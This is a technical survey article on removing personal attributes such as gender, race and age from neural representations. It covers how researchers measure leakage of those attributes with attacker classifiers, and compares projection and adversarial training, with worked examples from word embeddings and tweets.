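# Leakage of removed personal attributes from neural representations

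## What it means to remove an attribute and to recover it

A neural network that screens job applications or classifies the mood of a message first turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or an embedding, and makes its prediction from that list. The numbers often reveal the gender, race or age of the person behind the input, even when the task doesn't need that information. For more than a decade, researchers have built methods for deleting such attributes from representations. Other researchers, and sometimes the same ones, have then trained a new classifier on the cleaned representations and recovered the deleted attribute, a result called leakage.

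An encoder, which is one part of the network, turns an input $x$ into a representation $h$, and a classifier predicts the task label $y$ from $h$. The protected attribute $a$ is the personal property that someone wants to remove from $h$. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), for example, the encoder processed the words of a tweet in order and returned 300 numbers, from which a small classifier predicted whether the mood was positive or negative. Training adjusts the encoder and classifier together until they predict $y$ well, and it does not penalise the encoder for including other facts in $h$. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that $h$ can contain such facts even when they have almost no statistical connection with the label.

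### Why leaving the attribute out does not remove it

Withholding $a$ from the input, which the research literature calls fairness through unawareness, fails because of proxies, other features that correlate with $a$. The survey *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the standard example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans. The data contain postcodes but not skin colour, and the system can still treat applicants differently by race where postcode correlates with racial origin.

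A single strong proxy would be easy to delete. The harder case is a large number of weak ones. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, therefore measure the strength of proxies jointly, by training a classifier to predict the attribute from everything else in the data. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, did much the same with 348,000 résumés from applicants to American IT firms, half of them from men and half from women, paired so that experience, degree and skills were similar. They deleted names, e-mail addresses, words such as "waitress", and hobbies. A simple model based on word counts still reached an AUROC of 0.75 in predicting gender, and a larger language model reached 0.82. (AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one group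 than to a randomly chosen member of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Work on removal has two practical aims, fairness and privacy. A lender or employer may have a legal duty not to favour a group, and a cleaned representation would let one party take care of fairness while another builds any predictor it likes on top. Privacy matters because some systems compute $h$ on a user's phone and send only $h$ to a server, and hospitals have begun to share representations of medical images in place of the images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that releases representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. Others can also tell from these representations whether the patient has a chest tube, and so has had invasive treatment. A more speculative motive comes from AI safety. The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* gives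 reasons to be cautious about building advanced AI around human models, meaning knowledge of how people think, feel or behave, and keeping such knowledge out would also be a removal problem.

### Adversarial training and projection

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, trained to predict $a$ from $h$ while the encoder is still learning. Each round of training runs as follows.

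1. The encoder turns a batch of inputs into representations, and each $h$ goes both to the task classifier and to the adversary.
2. The training software computes two losses, which are measures of error: one for the classifier's predictions of $y$, one for the adversary's predictions of $a$.
3. It changes the classifier's weights so as to lower the loss on $y$, and the adversary's weights so as to lower the loss on $a$.
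4. It changes the encoder's weights so as to lower the loss on $y$ and *raise* the loss on $a$.

Written as an objective, this has two parts, which pull against each other:

$$\min_{\text{adv}} \; L(\text{adv}(h), a) \qquad\qquad \min_{\text{enc},\,c} \; L(c(h), y) - \lambda\, L(\text{adv}(h), a)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $c$ is the task classifier, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of removal relative to the task. Without the task term, the encoder could defeat any adversary by returning the same $h$ for every input, but $h$ would then be useless.

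Step 4 looks awkward to implement, because standard software lowers losses and here one of them has to go up. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a very simple way to do it. Networks learn by sending gradients backwards: for each weight, the software works out how a small change would alter the loss, starting at the output and moving back towards the input. Ganin and Lempitsky put an extra layer between encoder and adversary. In the forward pass this gradient reversal layer hands $h$ on unchanged, so the adversary works with the true representation. In the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. The adversary's own weights lie beyond the layer and improve in the ordinary way, while the encoder's weights $\theta$ get the adversary's gradient with its sign flipped:

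$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and $L_y$ and $L_a$ are the two losses. If making the seventh number in $h$ larger would help the adversary, the encoder learns to make it smaller.

Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as computer-generated ones, to work on real photographs, so they hid the kind of image from the adversary. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to gender and race, and traced adversarial learning of representations back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. They alternated between updating the encoder and updating the adversary. Their objective could include a third term that rewards an $h$ from which a decoder can rebuild $x$, which is useful when the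 task is not known in advance.

They also acknowledged that the encoder gets hardly any gradient if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one if it is too poor. They did not guarantee that the process converges, but observed that it often works in practice.

Projection is applied to the representations of an encoder that has already been trained. It finds the direction or directions along which the groups differ, then subtracts from every $h$ its component along them. *LEACE* (2023), a widely used refinement, computes the smallest such change, in the least-squares sense, that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the attribute.

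### Leakage, chance level and guardedness

To test whether removal worked, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, the attacker, on pairs of $h$ and $a$. The attacker has no access to the original inputs. If it predicts $a$ better than chance on examples it was not trained on, the attribute has leaked. The same kind of classifier is called a probe when it is used to study a network rather than to test removal.

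The adversary's own score cannot replace testing with a fresh attacker, because the encoder was trained to defeat that particular adversary. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, while a fresh attacker of the same design reached 56.0%. Similarly, Parasurama and Sedoc's gender classifier for résumés fell to an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing, after they deleted the 40,000 most predictive features. But they had not retrained it on the edited texts, and a fresh attacker might well have done better.

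Chance level is the best score someone can get without using $h$. For accuracy, it equals the largest group's share of the data, which is the score from always guessing that group. It is 50% in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data and 42.5% in one collection of face photographs that Song and Shmatikov used, which has more than two racial groups. For AUROC, chance level is 0.5 regardless of group sizes.

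Chance is not always the right baseline, though, because the task label may itself reveal the attribute. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other have $y = 1$. Predicting the group from $y$ alone then gives an AUROC of 0.70, by He and colleagues' formula of one half plus half the difference between the two rates. An attacker that scores 0.70 may therefore have found nothing in $h$ beyond the task label. The input can also reveal the attribute. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's internal representations, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98 for the better set. Predictions from counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The probes showed that the information was in $h$, but this is poor evidence that the chatbot had inferred anything about its users.

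Guardedness is the opposite of leakage, and it is always relative to a class of attackers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines $a$ as guarded against a class of classifiers if none of them predicts $a$ from $h$ better than a classifier that ignores $h$. The attribute is linearly guarded if the class is the linear classifiers, which add up the numbers in $h$ with fixed weights, and nonlinearly guarded if the class is all classifiers.

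*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when the average $h$ is the same in every group. The proof measures success by a convex loss, the kind that logistic regression and most other training methods minimise, and the result can fail if success is measured by accuracy instead. For example, let $h$ be a single number. In group A it is $-1$ for two thirds of people and $2$ for the rest; in group B it is $1$ for two thirds and $-2$ for the rest. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression predicts the same probability for everyone. Yet the rule "negative means A, positive means B" is right for two thirds of people.

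Projection equalises the averages on the sample used to compute it, so a fully trained linear probe scored on that same sample will get exactly 0.5. As He and colleagues point out, this result holds by construction and is no evidence about new data. It is also no evidence about nonlinear attackers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that earlier erasure methods remain vulnerable to them.

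### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"We removed gender from the representation" can mean that $h$ is statistically independent of $a$, that no attacker in a given class can recover $a$ from $h$, or that the system's decisions do not depend on $a$. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Independence means that $h$ has the same distribution in every group, so learning someone's $h$ doesn't change the odds on their group. The usual measure of dependence is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, which is zero when the two are independent. If a population is half men and half women, there is one bit of uncertainty about a person's gender. A representation that fully determines gender carries one bit of mutual information with it. One that consists of a single clue, right 75% of the time for men and women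 alike, carries about 0.19 bits. In practice, as Song and Shmatikov note, nobody can measure independence directly for a representation with hundreds of numbers, so some removal methods penalise an estimate of the mutual information instead.

Independence is the strongest of the three claims. It implies guardedness against every class of attacker, because $h$ contains no information about $a$, and guardedness against *all* classifiers is equivalent to independence. If the system decides from $h$ alone, independence also implies that decisions do not depend on $a$, in the sense that each decision is equally common in every group (the fairness literature calls this demographic parity). This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which no computation on $h$ can add information about $a$ that $h$ lacks. If the bank also uses the applicant's postcode, demographic parity is no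 longer guaranteed, even when $h$ is independent of $a$.

Demographic parity does not in general imply equality of odds, which means that decisions are equally common in every group among people with the same task label. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it does, after proving demographic parity for their set-up. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. In group A, the representation $h$ is 1 for those who would repay and 0 for the others, while in group B it is set by a fair coin toss. Half of each group has $h = 1$, so $h$ is independent of the group. But a bank that lends whenever $h = 1$ accepts every applicant from A who would repay and only half of those from B. A representation can therefore have marginal invariance (the same distribution in every group) without class-conditional invariance (the same distribution in every group among cases with the same label), and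 the reverse is also possible.

A representation can be guarded against a limited class of predictors and still depend on the removed attribute. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot decrypt them can use none of it. The paper's measure of usable information counts only what a stated class of predictors can extract, and computation such as decryption can increase it, whereas computation cannot increase mutual information.

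Guardedness against a limited class of predictors also does not guarantee that decisions will hide the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues draw four clusters of points on a plane, one in each quadrant. Women are in the upper right and lower left and men are in the other two, in equal numbers and at equal distances from the centre. Both groups therefore have the same average position, and no straight line separates them. However, an ordinary linear classifier with four outputs can sort the points into categories that match the quadrants, and anyone who learns a person's category then knows their gender. This leak is possible because choosing the highest of several scores is not a linear operation. For yes-or-no decisions, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a linear model does not leak in this way, but only under a stricter version of guardedness, which the example with averages of zero would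 fail.

Equal decisions across groups do not imply that the attribute is absent from $h$ either. A network may hold $a$ in one number of $h$ and give that number no weight when it decides. Its decisions would then be the same across groups, but any attacker could read the attribute from $h$. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks trained on artificial tasks encoded properties that the tasks did not require. A system that decides from $h$ can use the attribute only if $h$ contains information about it, but the presence of that information does not mean that the system uses it.

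Recent work on language models tentatively supports this. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models 620 constructed résumés without names or other direct identifiers, differing only in a short passage about activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background in about 76% of cases. When they scored the same résumés for a job, the differences between minority and Anglo candidates were less than 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao note that most models shortlisted every candidate and that the scores were close together, so the test could have missed a small effect.

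"Do not depend on" can also be read causally, to mean that changing the attribute alone would not change the decision. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, show that a model can meet this condition and still treat people unequally. They asked language models to draft workplace letters and varied the requests. Signing with a man's or a woman's name made no difference to the drafts, although the name's gender was encoded inside the model they examined. Phrasing the request with hedges, tag questions and "we" in place of "I", habits that linguists have found more often in women's writing, produced plainer and less formal letters. An audit that swapped only the names would have found no difference, even though women who write in that style would have received different letters.

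## Gender in word embeddings after projection

The best-known early attempt to remove gender by projection dealt with representations of words rather than people. A word embedding is a table that assigns each word a fixed vector, usually of a few hundred numbers. A training program computes the vectors from which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Developers used these ready-made tables as inputs to web search and software that processes CVs, and any stereotype in the table could pass into those systems.

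Differences between vectors also carry meaning. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the one for "woman", the nearest word to the result, apart from those three, is "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that the same arithmetic turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker". They used a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word.

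The analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out that the standard code cannot return a word from the question. Without that rule, the answer was "computer programmer". They don't doubt that the stereotypes exist, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had other evidence for them. An occupation's position between "he" and "she" correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it was.

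### Finding a gender direction and subtracting it

Bolukbasi and colleagues started from ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and took the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because words have several uses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). They therefore computed the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the differences, and scaled it to length 1. Call this gender direction $g$. For every word that is neutral by definition, they subtracted the component along $g$ and scaled the result back to length 1:

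$$h' = \frac{h - (h\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert h - (h\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

The dot product $h\cdot g$ multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. Between two vectors of length 1, it also measures similarity.

A made-up embedding with three numbers per word shows the effect of projection, using one pair of words to define the gender direction $g$. Let "she" be $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and "he" be $(-0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. Their difference is $(1.2,\,0,\,0)$, which rescales to $g = (1,\,0,\,0)$. Let "nurse" be $(0.28,\,0.96,\,0)$. Its similarity is 0.94 to "she" and 0.60 to "he", and its component along $g$ is 0.28. Subtracting $0.28\,g$ leaves $(0,\,0.96,\,0)$, which rescales to $(0,\,1,\,0)$. The similarity of "nurse" is now 0.80 to both pronouns. In a real embedding, $g$ does not line up with one coordinate, so the subtraction slightly changes nearly all of a word's 300 numbers.

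Words with a gender by definition, such as "queen" and "brother", kept their component along $g$. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 of these words using dictionary definitions, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries. They also equalised pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", making the two words differ only along $g$, so that "babysit" was equally close to both.

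The method worked well in its developers' own tests. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 automatically generated "he–she" analogies to be stereotyped before projection, and 6% after it. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point.

### Recovering the original bias

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested this embedding and a gender-neutral version of GloVe, a different method of computing word vectors. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) had changed GloVe's training to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate, which a user could then drop. One added loss term separates words that are male by definition from words that are female by definition in that coordinate. Another penalises neutral words for any component along the gender direction in the remaining coordinates.

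Gonen and Goldberg labeled each word male-biased or female-biased according to its position between "he" and "she" in the untreated embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then tried to recover these labels from the treated vectors in three ways.

- They took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words and had a standard algorithm, k-means, sort them into two clusters by closeness alone. If no bias remained, the clusters would match the labels about 50% of the time.
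- They counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours were male-biased. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he" and still have "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" around it. They correlated this count with the word's original bias.
- They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. This classifier is an attacker in the sense defined earlier, and chance is again 50%.

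| Test | word2vec, untreated | word2vec, projected | GloVe, standard | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbours vs. original bias, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours vs. original bias, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Attacker's accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Later studies confirm that bias remains, but their results differ on how tightly the words still cluster. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) found clustering accuracy unchanged at 99.9% or more in three of four Dutch embeddings. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with 500 male-biased and 500 female-biased words and got 74.3% for projected word2vec and 62.1% for projected GloVe.

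The attacker's score is better evidence than clustering, because clustering can fail to detect information that is still there. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection that removed the difference between group averages almost eliminated the clusters. The accuracy of a linear classifier sorting words into male-biased, female-biased and neutral fell to 34.18%, about chance. A nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6%, so in the terms used here, the bias was linearly guarded but not nonlinearly guarded.

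### Why stereotyped words stay together

Projection changes each word's relation to "he" and "she", but hardly changes the relations among the neutral words themselves. Gonen and Goldberg give this as the reason for their results, and a little arithmetic supports them. Suppose two words have similarity $s$ and components $p$ and $q$ along the gender direction. After projection and rescaling, their similarity is

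$$s' = \frac{s - pq}{\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}}$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the gender component of an occupation word averaged 0.08 in size. If two words each have a gender component of 0.08 and a similarity of 0.50, projection lowers their similarity to 0.497.

The clusters remain even with larger components. If the made-up embedding also includes "receptionist" as $(0.28,\,0.768,\,0.576)$ and "carpenter" as $(-0.28,\,0,\,-0.96)$, projection changes the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" from 0.82 to 0.80, and between "nurse" and "carpenter" from −0.08 to 0. A clustering algorithm would still group "nurse" with "receptionist", and anyone who knew the original bias of one could guess the other's.

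Projection weakened some associations between words that had little in common besides gender. By Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure, the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After projection, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of a line from "softball" to "football", although "bookkeeper" still was. Bolukbasi and colleagues called such links between neutral words indirect bias. They said its removal was hard to measure because nobody knows how much of a given similarity is due to gender.

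Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tested the effect of removing more directions from word2vec, GloVe and FastText. Removing the first principal component brought the average component of neutral words along the gender direction nearly to zero. Removing further principal components increasingly distorted the embedding but had no consistent effect on scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words, such as career and family terms, are to male and female words. A curved version of the gender direction does not seem to help either. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, built one from the same kind of word pairs, and it did no better than the straight one, including on indirect bias.

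Methods that learn from thousands of labelled words remove more gender information than those that learn from a few pairs. *Shielded Representations* (2023) reports that the correlation between professions' original bias and their neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.73 after iterative projection, which repeats the subtraction with newly found directions, and to 0.598 after a gradient-based variant. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) came close to complete removal by learning a projection that makes the whole distributions of male-biased and female-biased words match, not just their averages. With 125 dimensions kept, a nonlinear attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 51.8%.

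This lowered the correlation between the embedding's word similarities and human ratings from 0.70 to 0.64. Saillenfest and Lemberger also compared the half of the vocabulary nearest to each word before and after. The two sets overlapped by 76%, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated sets. Some loss is hard to avoid if the bias lies in the relations between words, because an embedding's usefulness also depends on those relations.

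### The defence of projection

Projection succeeded by its inventors' main measure. Gonen and Goldberg concede that it completely removes the gender direction from neutral words, but they object that this direction indicates a word's bias without determining it.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved a guarantee for projection in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. They define a word as unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its co-occurrence statistic, the number that the embedding is built to reproduce, is the same for both. Under three conditions, the projected vectors reproduce a table of statistics in which every neutral word is unbiased, as if the training text had been unbiased. The original vectors must reproduce the statistics exactly, they must not have been rescaled to length 1, and the projection must remove every direction spanned by the pair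 differences. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled their vectors and removed one principal component, so the theorem covers only a variant of their procedure.

The guarantee also holds only for the listed pairs. A word that is unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" may still be biased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman", and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words. They also criticise WEAT, which Gonen and Goldberg used, as did Kresin and colleagues, because it can rate "door" as significantly more male or significantly more female than "curtain", depending on the choice of comparison words. The evidence from WEAT therefore deserves less weight than the attacker's 88.88%, which does not depend on WEAT.

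Projection can also reduce gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues tested such systems on sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to someone in a stereotypically male or female job. With ordinary GloVe, the system scored 30.2 points higher when the pronoun fitted the stereotype than when it did not. The gap was 15.7 points with projected GloVe and 20.5 with the gender-neutral version. Projection ought to help with this task because the system has to link occupations with pronouns, and projection equalises those similarities.

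Wang and colleagues improved on these results by first removing a direction that they associate with word frequency. Clustering accuracy on GloVe fell to 55.5% for 500 male-biased and 500 female-biased words. But they chose the direction by running the clustering test on the 500 most biased words of each kind and keeping the best result, which partly explains the low score. Their smaller gap on the pronoun task is more convincing because they did not select for it. The association of male and female names with career and family words barely changed, with a WEAT effect size of 1.55 after plain projection and 1.53 after their method.

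### A word's association and a person's gender

The gender labels in these tests describe words rather than people. In Gonen and Goldberg's experiments, the label for "nurse" is based on where the original embedding placed the word between "he" and "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that word embeddings contain "no clear individuals". Recovering the label is formally leakage, but the attacker learns only about the word's gender association in news articles and nothing about any particular nurse.

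The difference matters most for privacy, because these embeddings represent words and there is no individual to protect. For fairness, Gonen and Goldberg argue that the remaining associations could still do harm. They did not train a CV classifier, but they suggest that one trained on biased hiring decisions might learn to prefer some male-biased words and extend that preference to other male-biased words close to them in the embedding space.

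In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained networks to predict people's occupations from their online biographies, using different versions of GloVe as input. They then trained an attacker to predict each person's gender from the network's internal representation. The attacker scored 0.86 with ordinary GloVe and 0.88 with projected GloVe, while always guessing the more common gender would score about 0.54. Projection also made the occupation classifier less fair. Among people who held a given job, the difference between the shares of men and women it classified correctly rose from 0.091 to 0.119, averaged over 28 occupations.

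Prost and colleagues' explanation is that standard projection leaves gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" unchanged but removes the small, erratic gender components of neutral words. Neutral words make up about 95% of a biography, and their gender components had been obscuring the clear signal from the gendered words. When they projected *all* words and also equalised the pairs, so that "he" and "she" received the same vector, the attacker's score fell to 0.66 and the gap in correct classifications fell to 0.069, with almost no loss of accuracy on occupations. Projecting all words without equalising left the gap at 0.103, still worse than no treatment.

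An attacker's score of 0.66 is well above 0.54, even though the network could no longer distinguish "he" from "she". The remaining clues must come from other differences between men's and women's biographies, including their jobs, since the network was trained to detect occupation and the share of women varies greatly between occupations.

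## Race, gender and age in tweets after adversarial training

Adversarial training takes place while the encoder is still learning, so unlike projection, it could in principle keep a personal attribute out of $h$ from the start. Elazar and Goldberg tried this on tweets, where the attribute belongs to an author rather than to a word. For race, gender and age, they found a gap between the adversary's score and a newly trained attacker's.

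### Tweets, tasks and labels

Elazar and Goldberg had lending, insurance and hiring in mind, but they knew of no suitable public data on such decisions. They instead used two harmless tasks whose labels they could extract from Twitter automatically. In the sentiment task, the network predicts whether a tweet originally contained happy or sad emojis, which the researchers had deleted. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet mentioned another user, after the researchers deleted the user names. Neither task is inherently connected to the author's race, gender or age.

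The race labels come from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. The corpus creators estimated race from the author's location and the words in the tweet, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets whose label had a probability above 80%. They treated African-American English as a proxy for non-Hispanic black authors and Standard American English as a proxy for non-Hispanic white ones. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that these labels are dialect-based proxies and not self-reported. "Race" in these experiments therefore largely means dialect, which text is bound to predict well. Elazar and Goldberg call it an extreme case for that reason.

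The gender and age labels come from PAN16, a collection of tweets by 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Annotators looked up each user's LinkedIn profile, judged gender from the name and photograph, and worked out age from a birth date or the year the user started a degree. The two age groups are 18–34 and 35 or older.

Elazar and Goldberg trained on about 160,000 tweets from each source and tested on 10,000 more. They balanced the data so that each group wrote half of the tweets with each task label. Chance accuracy for guessing the author's group is therefore 50%, and knowing the group does not help predict the task label.

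The encoder was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that updated a vector of 300 numbers after every word, and $h$ is the vector after the last word. The task classifier, the adversary and the attacker were small networks with one hidden layer each.

### Leakage before and after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg first trained networks to predict each attribute directly, to measure how well it could be predicted from the tweets. They then trained attackers to predict the attributes from the outputs of encoders trained only on the task and of encoders also trained against an adversary.

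| Task and attribute | Trained directly on the attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

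The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in all four cases, but the amount of leakage removed varied a lot. If leakage is measured as the attacker's accuracy above 50%, adversarial training removed about three fifths of the leakage of race under the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of the leakage of gender. In the sentiment case, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Reversing its answers would give 51.0%, so Elazar and Goldberg report the gap to the attacker as 5 points.

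Real data are rarely balanced, so they also built a version in which one group wrote 80% of the tweets with one sentiment and 20% of those with the other. Race then helped predict sentiment, and leakage without an adversary rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, because otherwise it could have scored well by predicting race from sentiment alone.

Ready-made encoders also leak these attributes. From the representations of DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict the most suitable emoji, attackers predicted race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. Networks trained directly on these attributes were about as accurate.

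Memorisation might explain the gap between adversary and attacker. The encoder and the adversary could together have removed the attributes from the representations of the training tweets without learning a rule that works on others. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and scoring them on the other 10%. If memorisation were the cause, these attackers would have scored about 50%, but they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 further tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker predicted race with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.0% on the original test tweets, and the higher figure is more relevant to anyone deploying such an encoder.

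Elazar and Goldberg also swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a well-guarded one to find the source of the leak. An encoder has a table of word vectors and a network that combines them. The attacker scored 59.3% with leaky word vectors and a guarded network, and 67.8% with guarded word vectors and a leaky network, so most of the leakage came from how the network combined words. Rare words seem to contribute as well. Words were significantly less frequent in tweets that the attackers classified consistently than in tweets they could only guess at, perhaps because a rare word gets too few updates during training to lose its association with a group.

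### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

A stronger adversary might force the encoder to remove more. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, changed its weight $\lambda$, and trained several adversaries at once from different random starting points. The table gives the attacker's accuracy after each change. The two middle rows show the best of five settings, which makes those changes look slightly more effective than they are.

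| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 300 units, $\lambda = 1$ | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger hidden layer, best size | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Different $\lambda$, best value | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Every method reduced leakage in some cases, but none was best for all three attributes or brought the attacker's accuracy down to 50%. Combining the methods did not improve the results. When the adversarial training was too strong, the sentiment classifier learned late or not at all. With $\lambda = 5$, it never did better than guessing. With five adversaries, it guessed for the first five passes through the data before it began to learn, and with ten it did not learn at all.

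On the unbalanced data, a single adversary of the ordinary size, 300 units, lowered the leakage of race from 73.5% to 60.6%, and five of them lowered it to 58.6%. A single larger adversary reduced leakage less, with the attacker scoring between 63.8% and 69.4%.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The encoder only has to produce an $h$ from which the adversary's current weights fail to predict the attribute, which is often much easier than producing an $h$ from which *no* weights could predict it.

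A toy encoder shows the difference. Let $a$ be $1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other, and let the representation be a single number $h = s\,a$, where $s$ is the encoder's trainable weight. The adversary multiplies $h$ by its own weight $w$ and predicts the group from the sign of the result. Its predictions are all correct if $w$ and $s$ have the same sign, and all wrong if they have opposite signs.

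If both weights start at 1, the adversary scores 100%. The encoder can then change $s$ to $-1$, which drops the adversary's score to 0%. The adversary responds by changing $w$ to $-1$ and scores 100% again, until the encoder next flips the sign. The adversary's score averages 50% over the rounds, but $h$ reveals each person's group with certainty in every round. If we freeze the encoder at any point, a new attacker needs only one example from each group to reach 100%.

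Actual training changes the weights gradually, but the outcome is similar. With the logistic loss $L = \log(1 + e^{-ws})$, equal step sizes and very small steps, the two weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{s}{1+e^{ws}} \qquad\qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -\frac{w}{1+e^{ws}}$$

Therefore $w^2 + s^2$ is constant, and the pair $(w, s)$ moves around a circle. The adversary is right on two quarters of the circle and wrong on the other two. The only resting point is the centre, where $s = 0$ and $h$ contains nothing about the group, and training never gets any closer to it.

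The adversary can also score exactly 50% when $h$ fully reveals the attribute. Suppose $h$ is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and the adversary uses a threshold of 0.5. If the encoder adds 1 to everyone's $h$, the adversary puts everyone in the same group and is right half the time. A new attacker would use a threshold of 1.5 and make no mistakes.

These toy examples show what can happen, but they don't establish what happened in Elazar and Goldberg's network, which had far more weights. They are consistent with the finding that five adversaries worked better than one on race, since a change that stops one adversary from predicting race may not stop the other four.

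Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, prove that a related form of adversarial training ends without leakage if, among other things, the adversary is always as good as any classifier could be and the training converges. The training in the first toy example never meets the convergence condition, although the adversary has all the capacity it needs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested their encoders with freshly trained networks rather than relying on the theorem. They report nearly random scores on eight datasets, including tweets from DIAL and PAN16.

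However, a fresh attacker can fail even when the information is still present. Akbari and colleagues describe an erasure experiment on biographies in which neural-network attackers scored at chance while a support vector machine, another type of classifier, reached about 80%. After the researchers reduced the same representations to fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the information had been there and the networks had failed to learn to use it. An adversary can fail in the same way, and its task is harder because the representations keep changing during training.

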